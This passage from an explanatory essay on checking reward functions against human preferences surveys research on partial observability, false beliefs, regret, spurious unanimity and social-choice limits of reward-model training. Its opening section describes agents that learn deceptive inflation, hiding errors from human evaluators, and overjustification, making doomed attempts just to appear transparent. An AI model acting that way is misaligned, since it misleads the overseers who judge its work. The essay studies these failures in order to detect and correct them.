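But too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the person is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1, but the person would estimate its return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the result has an expected return of −2.5, which looks better to the person. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

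Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy with the highest apparent return but not the highest true return must show at least one of these behaviours, compared with a policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return. Asking more people doesn't help if they all read the same log with the same suspicions.

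A learning algorithm can try to correct for what people believe. One such algorithm, given the exact beliefs of simulated people, found the truly best policy in three of four settings where the ordinary method had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the fourth setting, the even-odds example above, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can't learn from people's judgements how much each kind of success is worth.

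The preference comparison test is easier to fix, at least for pairs built by hand, because the tester knows what happened in each trajectory and can tell people about it, including the hidden error. This is harder with recordings of real behaviour, where the tester may be fooled too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They propose working out what people believe happened and applying the feedback to that, so praise for the hand would count as praise for grasping. A tester could do something similar by asking people to describe each trajectory before comparing the two. A fuller description won't help, though, if people can see everything but lack the skill to judge it,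 as may happen with a long mathematical proof.

### False beliefs about the agent and its world

People may judge a drive by what they expect the car to do as well as by what they see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long road away from the cliff. The short road is better for an expert driver and worse for a clumsy one.

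Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 point for each minute of driving and 1,000 for a fall. A ten-minute drive along the cliff that arrives safely has a return of −10, and a twenty-minute drive on the long road has a return of −20. People who think the car is clumsy may still prefer the second drive, so the reward function fails the check. If the car falls on one trip in 20, the cliff road has an expected return of 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −59.5, which is worse than −20. The failure is therefore a false alarm, because a clumsy car would get a higher expected return by taking the long road, as those people prefer.

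If people overestimate the car's skill, a faulty reward function can pass the check. Suppose the penalty for a fall is only 100 points. At the same risk, the cliff road has an expected return of −14.5, so the clumsy car would take it under this reward function. People who believe the car never makes mistakes would also choose the cliff road, so they would see nothing wrong.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real judgements by showing people 15 pairs of simulated drives. All the driving was legal, but one drive in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept the 146 who passed the attention checks, and randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group.

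The people who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extremely high confidence, and watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. So the study is reasonable evidence that what people see beforehand can change their preferences, but weaker evidence that this happens because of their beliefs about the car's competence.

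In a separate simulation with cliffs, the researchers varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the simulated judges thought it did. Judges with accurate beliefs produced the best agent at three of the four levels of randomness. At the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, judges who thought it never did so produced a better agent than accurate judges did (an average return of 3.1 compared with 1.5).

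Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges representative examples of the agent's current behaviour. Before training there is no agent to show, but a tester can state the risk and ask people to compare lotteries, such as a 5% chance of falling on the short road against certain arrival on the long one. People's answers then don't depend on their guesses about the car's skill.

People can be wrong about the environment too. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor confuses the two, so a reward for pressing the switch they believe is safe leads the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a reward function misspecified if some policy that is optimal under it in the real environment violates the person's expectations about which states the agent will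 reach or avoid.

They use the switches to argue that sometimes no single reward function can meet those expectations in both the imagined and the real environment. In this example, that is true only if the reward must be for pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state works in both, because the agent will press whichever switch really leads there. Likewise, supervisors in the test who compare "press the left switch" with "press the right switch" may all choose the unsafe one, but they will choose correctly if each trajectory includes the state it leads to.

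*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid quickly and loses 1 point for each step. In one clip, the robot takes a step to the left edge, away from the treasure. In the other, it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right may prefer the first clip. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that people know how the grid works could then assign a high reward to the left edge itself. That reward function would pass a check against this person's preference, but it would send the robot the wrong way.

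Their solution is to assume that people add an estimate of the future to what they see:

$$\text{score of a clip} = \text{sum of its rewards} + V(\text{last state})$$

The algorithm learns both the rewards and $V$, the person's estimate of how well things will go from each state, so the false belief about wrapping ends up in $V$ and doesn't distort the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy proved that this recovers a reward function that represents the right preferences even when people's beliefs are wrong, provided that a reward function can express those preferences and that people expect the effects of any clip to fade eventually.

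Even when people's beliefs are correct, the correct reward function can fail the preference comparison test. Someone who understands the grid prefers the clip of two steps towards the treasure to the clip of one step to the left, but the correct reward function gives the first a return of −2 and the second −1. This happens because the clips end before either robot reaches the treasure. If the treasure is four cells to the right of the start and both robots continue until they reach it, the first takes four steps and the second takes six, so the correct reward function also ranks the first higher.

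### Judging a clip by its prospects

Short clips are common in reward learning, and the usual assumption is that people compare the rewards collected in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure *regret*. When actions have predictable results, it is

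$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{first state}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{last state})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the best return still available from a state. Regret is zero if every decision was optimal.

One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. If the reward is −50 for a crash and −1 for a scrape, the first clip has a return of 0 and the second −1, so the first is better by rewards alone. But the first car's best possible return was 0 at the start of the clip and is −50 by the end, so its regret is 50. The second car could do no better than a scrape, so its regret is 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, so a perfectly good reward function would fail a check that compares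 the clips' returns with people's preferences.

To see which account fits real judgements better, the researchers collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about clips of a delivery van in a grid. The participants first learned the dollar value of each outcome, such as gaining $50 for reaching the destination or losing $50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers then measured how well each account predicted the choices, using a loss where lower is better. Regret scored 0.57, the sum of rewards 0.62 and guessing 0.69. These losses correspond to giving the actual choice a geometric mean probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret's advantage is modest, but people favoured clips in which the van's prospects improved more even when the difference in collected rewards was held constant.

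Clips can also produce false passes, even if people judge only the rewards they see. Suppose a van should reach its destination quickly, so each step should have a reward of −1, but the designer accidentally sets it to +1. In clips of equal length, the mistake adds the same amount to both returns and doesn't change their order, so the faulty reward function passes every comparison that the correct one passes. Comparing complete trips of different lengths exposes the fault, because the faulty reward function ranks a ten-step trip above a four-step one.

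Complete trajectories from the same start state largely remove the difference between regret and return. Once a trip is over, no more reward is available, so $V^*$ of the last state is zero. $V^*$ of the first state is the same for both trips and cancels:

$$\text{regret}(\tau_B) - \text{regret}(\tau_A) = G(\tau_A) - G(\tau_B)$$

The trajectory with the higher return therefore has the lower regret, so it makes no difference whether people judge by return or by regret. This is another reason for the test to compare whole drives from the same start.

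The cancellation works only if actions have predictable results. Suppose one car runs a red light and arrives safely, while another stops at the light and a truck hits it from behind. Stopping was the better decision but had the worse outcome. Someone who prefers the second drive is judging the driving, so a reward function that correctly ranks the outcomes would fail the test. The tester has to make clear that people are choosing the course of events they would rather see happen.

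Wording alone may not be enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried several ways of getting people to judge clips of a similar delivery van by a particular standard. The table shows where people's preferences moved significantly towards the intended standard:

| Method | People per group | Sum of rewards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
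| Displaying each clip's score | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people, then testing on the same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people, then testing on a different task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes | No |

For the last method, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question may have had little effect partly because people already tend to judge by regret. When the researchers added chance to the task, a question meant to focus people on expected outcomes moved them significantly towards regret instead. The groups were small, but the results suggest that testers should try out their questions rather than assume that people read them as intended. Showing people each clip's score had a strong effect but doesn't help with the test, because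 the score comes from a reward function already known to be correct.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even people who see everything and understand the question may agree only because their disagreements cancel out, which economists call *spurious unanimity*. In the best-known example, from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two opponents both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning.

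Suppose each man values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. With an 85% chance of winning, the duel is worth

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10$$

to each of them, so both prefer it to not fighting. But for the duel to be worthwhile, a man's chance of winning has to be above 5/6, and two opponents can't both have such a chance. Whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5. A reward function that ranks the duel below staying at home contradicts a unanimous preference and is still right, while one that ranks it higher would get a false pass.

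Something similar could happen with a taxi fleet. A shopkeeper wants more traffic on the high street, and a resident wants less. Both support a new routing rule for the taxis because the shopkeeper expects it to bring cars in and the resident expects it to keep them out. Their agreement is no evidence that the rule is good for both.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that unanimous preferences have no authority unless people also share their reasons, meaning their values and probabilities. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational. Two duellists can each have a coherent reason for fighting, and the problem comes from combining those reasons.

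For the preference comparison test, however, this condition is too strict. A passenger and a cyclist may both prefer a parked car to a crash because each fears for their own life. Their different reasons don't make the agreement less trustworthy. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a weaker condition, which requires only that some set of beliefs would justify everyone's preference if they all held it. The parked car meets this condition and the duel doesn't. A tester can apply it by giving everyone the same probabilities. If both duellists had to assume the same chance of winning, at least one would refuse to fight. Comparisons between single trajectories avoid the problem because they involve no probabilities to disagree about.

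People can also share a false belief because each lacks a different piece of information. *Bayesian social aggregation*, a 2024 article in *Theoretical Economics*, calls this "complementary ignorance". Suppose a car will crash if and only if its brakes are worn and the road is icy. A mechanic knows the brakes are worn but thinks there is only a 1% chance of ice. A road worker knows about the ice but thinks there is only a 1% chance of worn brakes. Both put the risk of a crash at 1% and are happy for the car to set out, though it is certain to crash. Their shared belief meets the weaker condition, so they would discover the mistake only by talking to each other.

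### Are preferences the wrong standard?

These remedies all assume that well-informed preferences are a good standard. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that these preferences change over time and between contexts. Some values may have no common scale for trading them off. Expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, since a person can want something terrible and still have consistent preferences. Mongin makes the related point about welfare that a smoker may prefer to continue even though stopping would be better overall.

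Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with the norms for its social role, such as those for a good assistant, and have all relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on these norms. Different systems could then follow different norms, and nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one ranking.

What people like can conflict with the rules they endorse. Suppose everyone in a town, including its pedestrians, likes taxis that roll through stop signs when the street looks empty. If asked what rule taxis should follow, the same people might insist on a full stop, because they know that a street can look empty when it isn't. A reward function that penalises rolling through the sign would pass a comparison with that rule but fail a comparison with what people like, and judged by the rule, that failure would be a false alarm.

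A defender of the test can accept most of this criticism. The test doesn't require anyone to have a complete ranking, to put all their values on one scale or to behave as expected utility theory says. It uses a few preferences as evidence of error in the reward function, but doesn't require the agent to satisfy people's preferences. When everyone prefers a parked car to a crash and the reward function ranks the crash higher, by far the most likely explanation is a mistake in the reward function.

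The tester can also use negotiated norms to get comparisons for the same arithmetic. Under any plausible norm for a taxi, staying parked is better than crashing, so the tester can ask which of two drives better fits what a taxi should do.

This defence works best for a reward function with a narrow job, such as driving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's values across all of life, and choosing better comparisons doesn't resolve that doubt. The defence also weakens when designers adjust a reward function until it matches every answer, because the preferences then determine what the agent pursues. Before changing the rewards, designers should ask people why they chose as they did. If people preferred the hidden installation failure because they thought nothing had gone wrong, designers should show them the error and ask again.

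## What can be tested when stakeholders disagree?

Suppose three stakeholders rank four outcomes of a taxi trip:

| Stakeholder | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Fast drive | Careful drive | Parked | Crash |
| Pedestrian | Parked | Careful drive | Fast drive | Crash |
| Operator | Careful drive | Fast drive | Parked | Crash |

The four outcomes form six pairs. All three people rank everything else above the crash, which gives three agreed preferences. The passenger and the pedestrian disagree about the other three pairs. The preference comparison test can therefore check only the three pairs that involve the crash. Any reward function that gives the crash the lowest return passes, whatever order it gives the other three outcomes.

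The set of agreed preferences is the intersection of the individual rankings, and mathematicians call it a partial order. It is transitive, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, everyone prefers A to C. But unlike a reward function's ranking, it can leave pairs unranked.

### How often does everyone agree?

If people ranked outcomes at random, agreement would disappear quickly as more people joined. Whichever outcome the first person prefers in a pair, each of the others has a one-in-two chance of preferring the same one. The chance that $n$ people agree is therefore

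$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} = 2^{1-n}$$

This is 25% for three people, 6.25% for five and 0.2% for ten.

Real preferences overlap far more because people share interests. If everyone ranks the crash last and orders the other three outcomes at random, they all still agree on three of the six pairs, however many people take part. People also tend to agree when two outcomes differ in only one respect.

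Measured rates of unanimous agreement are well above chance. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) used data from groups of five people who had each ranked four statements on a debated topic. Its results imply that all five agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs of Chinese paintings. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, all three annotators agreed on 39.2% of items. Figures in *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) imply a lower rate of about 21% for four people who compared answers from language models.

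| What people judged | People | Full agreement | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements on a debated topic | 5 | about 25% | 6.25% |
| Chinese paintings (three possible answers) | 5 | 42.4% | 1.2% |
| Social intelligence test (four possible answers) | 3 | 39.2% | 6.25% |
| Language-model answers (two choices or a tie) | 4 | about 21% | 3.7% |

The share of pairs with an agreed preference may be lower than the table suggests where people could call a pair a tie. But a lack of full agreement doesn't always mean conflict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the same language-model answers and found clear disagreement about which was better on 39% of pairs. On about another 40%, people didn't all give the same answer, but they didn't clearly take opposite sides either.

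### Copying one stakeholder

A reward function can pass every test of unanimity and still reflect only one person's preferences. If a designer copies the passenger's ranking exactly, the reward function can't contradict an agreed preference, because the passenger shares every preference that all three people hold. A copy of the pedestrian's ranking would pass too, even though it ranks staying parked above every drive. The same is true for preferences over lotteries if the designer also copies the person's attitude to risk.

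The designer could even pick a stakeholder by drawing lots, a rule that economists call random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. The reward function passes the test no matter who wins the draw. The test therefore protects people only from mistakes that all of them would object to.

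### The weights that unanimity leaves open

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what respect for unanimous preferences over lotteries implies. Suppose each person's preferences fit expected utility theory, so that numbers $u_i$ can represent them. If a reward function always ranks one lottery above another when everyone prefers it, and there is at least one such pair, the return must be a weighted sum:

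$$G(\tau) = w_1 u_1(\tau) + w_2 u_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n u_n(\tau) + c$$

The theorem's only restrictions on the weights are that none can be negative and at least one must be positive, so a reward function can copy one stakeholder and give everyone else a weight of zero.

The reason is geometric. Each person's utilities define an arrow pointing towards the lotteries that person prefers, and the reward function defines another, pointing towards lotteries with higher expected return. The weighted sums are exactly the arrows inside the cone that the people's arrows span. If the reward function's arrow lay outside this cone, some change in the probabilities would lower the expected return even though everyone preferred it.

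In the taxi example, suppose everyone's utility for staying parked is 0:

| | Fast | Careful | Parked | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Pedestrian | −4 | −1 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Operator | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Sum, equal weights | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3,000 |
| Sum, passenger's weight 5 | 13 | 12 | 0 | −7,000 |
| Sum, pedestrian's weight 6 | −19 | −1 | 0 | −8,000 |

The careful drive ranks first when all stakeholders have equal weight. The fast drive ranks first when the passenger counts five times as much as each of the others, and the parked car ranks first when the pedestrian counts six times as much. The reward functions from all three weightings are consistent with every unanimous preference.

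Comparisons that include lotteries rule out some reward functions that comparisons between single outcomes allow. All three people prefer the careful drive to a coin toss between the fast drive and staying parked. The careful drive is worth 2, −1 and 3 to them, while the toss is worth 1.5, −2 and 1. A reward function that ranks the careful drive below both the fast drive and staying parked therefore fails, although it passes every comparison between two certain outcomes.

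*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a version of the theorem in which the ranking must also treat people symmetrically, which leaves only the plain sum of utilities. But preferences don't fix the scale of a person's utilities, so we could double the passenger's utilities, which would make the passenger count twice as much in the sum. Equal weights are meaningful only after someone decides how to compare one person's gains with another's, and unanimous preferences can't settle that.

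### Whose preferences count?

Adding a stakeholder can remove agreed preferences but can never create one. Leaving someone out has the opposite effect. Without the pedestrian, the passenger and the operator agree on five of the six pairs, including that both drives are better than staying parked. A reward function that ranks the parked car first would then fail, but only because the check omits the pedestrian's preferences.

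Designers can also count too many people as stakeholders. If they include a scrap dealer who profits from wrecks and ranks the crash first, all three agreed preferences disappear, leaving nothing to test. A designer who wants a reward function to pass therefore has a reason to define stakeholders broadly, and a critic has the opposite incentive. It would be safer to settle the list, and the reasons for it, before anyone computes a return.

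The choice of judges mattered in Jha's data. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite answers on 9.2% of these (about 265). Anyone who had hired only one group would have recorded each of those reversals as an agreed preference. Some of the reversals are probably due to chance, since two pairs of judges from the same group would sometimes disagree too.

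Averages can hide such conflicts. Both groups still ranked the six language models that wrote the answers in the same order. Using a language model in place of people still involves choosing between the groups, because the three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers' majority about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority.

### Ranking the disputed pairs

To test a reward function on pairs that stakeholders rank differently, designers need a ranking from some other source. The meaning of a mismatch between the reward function and that ranking depends on the source.

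A regulator can settle some pairs by law, for example with a speed limit that the fast drive breaks. A mismatch then shows only that the reward function departs from the rules, and the rules may need to change with the situation. Chang and colleagues, who ranked groups of traffic rules by priority, suggest that for an ambulance on duty, making progress could outrank staying on the correct side of the road.

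Majority voting can rank every pair in the taxi example. Two of the three people prefer the careful drive to the fast one, two prefer the fast drive to staying parked, and two prefer the careful drive to staying parked. If the reward function ranks one of these pairs the other way, it matches the minority's preference. That may be justified if the majority's choice would benefit the majority a little and harm the minority a lot.

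But majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the passenger's ranking stays the same, but the pedestrian now ranks parked first, then fast, then careful, because a fast car is gone sooner. The operator now ranks careful first, then parked, then fast. Majorities then prefer fast to careful, careful to parked, and parked to fast. Every reward function contradicts at least one of these preferences, so a mismatch no longer shows that a better reward function exists. If people rank three outcomes at random, the chance of a cycle is about 6% with three people and 9% with a very large number of people. With many randomly ranked outcomes, a cycle among some of them is almost certain.

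Copeland's rule avoids cycles by ranking outcomes by the number of majority contests each one wins, though some may tie. It never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers A to B, A beats B. A also beats everything B beats, because anyone who ranks B above a third outcome must rank A above it too. A therefore wins at least one more contest than B.

Bradley–Terry training, the usual method for reward models, amounts to a different voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

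*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Two choose red, green, blue, and three choose blue, red, green. A Borda count gives a colour one point each time a person ranks it above another, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. Whether a reward function matches a Borda ranking can therefore depend on which other outcomes were compared.

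A weighted sum can account for how strongly people feel, which votes don't show. If two people each gain 1 from the fast drive and the third loses 5, the careful drive has the higher total. If the third person loses only 1, the fast drive does. The vote is two to one for the fast drive in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals the mix of preferences in the population. Someone still has to choose the weights, so a mismatch between the reward function and the weighted sum shows only that the reward function conflicts with that choice.

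Designers can also run a separate test for each stakeholder and report all the results. The table shows how many of the six pairs four reward functions rank as each stakeholder does. All four put the crash last:

| Order of the other outcomes | Passenger | Pedestrian | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, careful, parked | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Parked, careful, fast | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Careful, fast, parked | 5 | 4 | 6 |
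| Careful, parked, fast | 4 | 5 | 5 |

All four pass the test of unanimity, but in the table the first two each match one person's preferences and contradict another's on every disputed pair. The last two do better for the stakeholder they agree with least, matching that person on four pairs instead of three. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a related method for language models that learns several reward functions for different groups and then maximises the utility of the worst-off group.

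When stakeholders rank two outcomes in opposite orders, any reward function that doesn't score them equally will contradict someone's ranking. Such a mismatch is therefore not an error in itself, but repeated mismatches with the same person's rankings may be a reason to change the reward function.

### When training reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model trained on everyone's judgements can get even the unanimous ones wrong. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved this for reward functions that are weighted sums of measured quantities. The result holds even if training finds the best possible fit and each person has ranked every outcome.

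We can adapt their construction to four drives. Two passengers value each second saved at 1 and each point of smoothness at 3. One resident wants cars to go slowly, so each second saved is worth −1, and doesn't care about smoothness. Time and smoothness are measured relative to drive C:

| Drive | Seconds saved | Smoothness | Value to each passenger | Value to the resident | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
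| A | 200 | 100 | 500 | −200 | 0.86 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 400 | −100 | 0.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.004 |

All three people prefer D to C, the passengers because D is smoother and the resident because it is slower. They disagree about every other pair. If we fit the weights to all their comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, we get about 0.0032 per second saved and 0.0022 per point of smoothness. With these weights, D has a lower reward than C, so the reward function reverses the only unanimous preference in the data.

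A better reward function was available, since the passengers' own weights rank D above C. Training doesn't find it because the same two weights have to fit all six pairs. On a disputed pair, a large difference in reward fits some people's answers better but others' much worse, so the disagreements keep the weights small. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this limit to a budget. Comparisons between very different drives have the most influence on how training allocates it. C and D are so similar that reversing their order to the correct one, while keeping the same margin, would lower the loss on that pair by only 0.004 per person, out of a total of about 3.9.

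Ge and colleagues proved that the problem can arise with any loss function from a broad family that includes the usual one. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof but say it can be corrected. Replacing individual votes with the majority's choice on each pair doesn't solve the problem, because every rule that uses only majority choices can reverse a unanimous preference when the reward function has to be a weighted sum. Without that restriction, Copeland's rule preserves unanimous preferences, but there may be no weights that produce its ranking.

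Their repair makes unanimous preferences a strict requirement. It fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers only the outcomes that some set of weights can put there without violating a unanimous preference, and it chooses the one with the most majority wins. This always works if a weighted sum can represent each person's ranking, because any one person's ranking satisfies every unanimous preference.

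The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. Nasipuri and colleagues measured the rate on the rankings of debate statements, using 500 groups at a time and 768 features for each statement. The usual training method reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of those that only a majority held. A method that penalises such reversals directly reduced the figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. They tested both methods on the comparisons used to fit them, so the results don't show how well either would rank new statements.

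Reversals can still occur with more flexible reward functions. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with limits on their parameters. But their examples need more outcomes as the reward function becomes more flexible, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112. Large reward models also learn their own features instead of using fixed ones, so we can infer little from these proofs about how often such models reverse unanimous preferences.

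The choice of training data may help. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. In the driving example, the comparison between C and D would then have more influence. Real datasets don't meet these conditions exactly, and even if they did, the weighted sum could still go against majority preferences.

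Testers should check a trained reward model on the pairs in its own training data where stakeholders agreed unanimously. Passing this test proves little, but if the model reverses one of these preferences, it conflicts with what stakeholders agreed on, even though it was trained on the correct answer.
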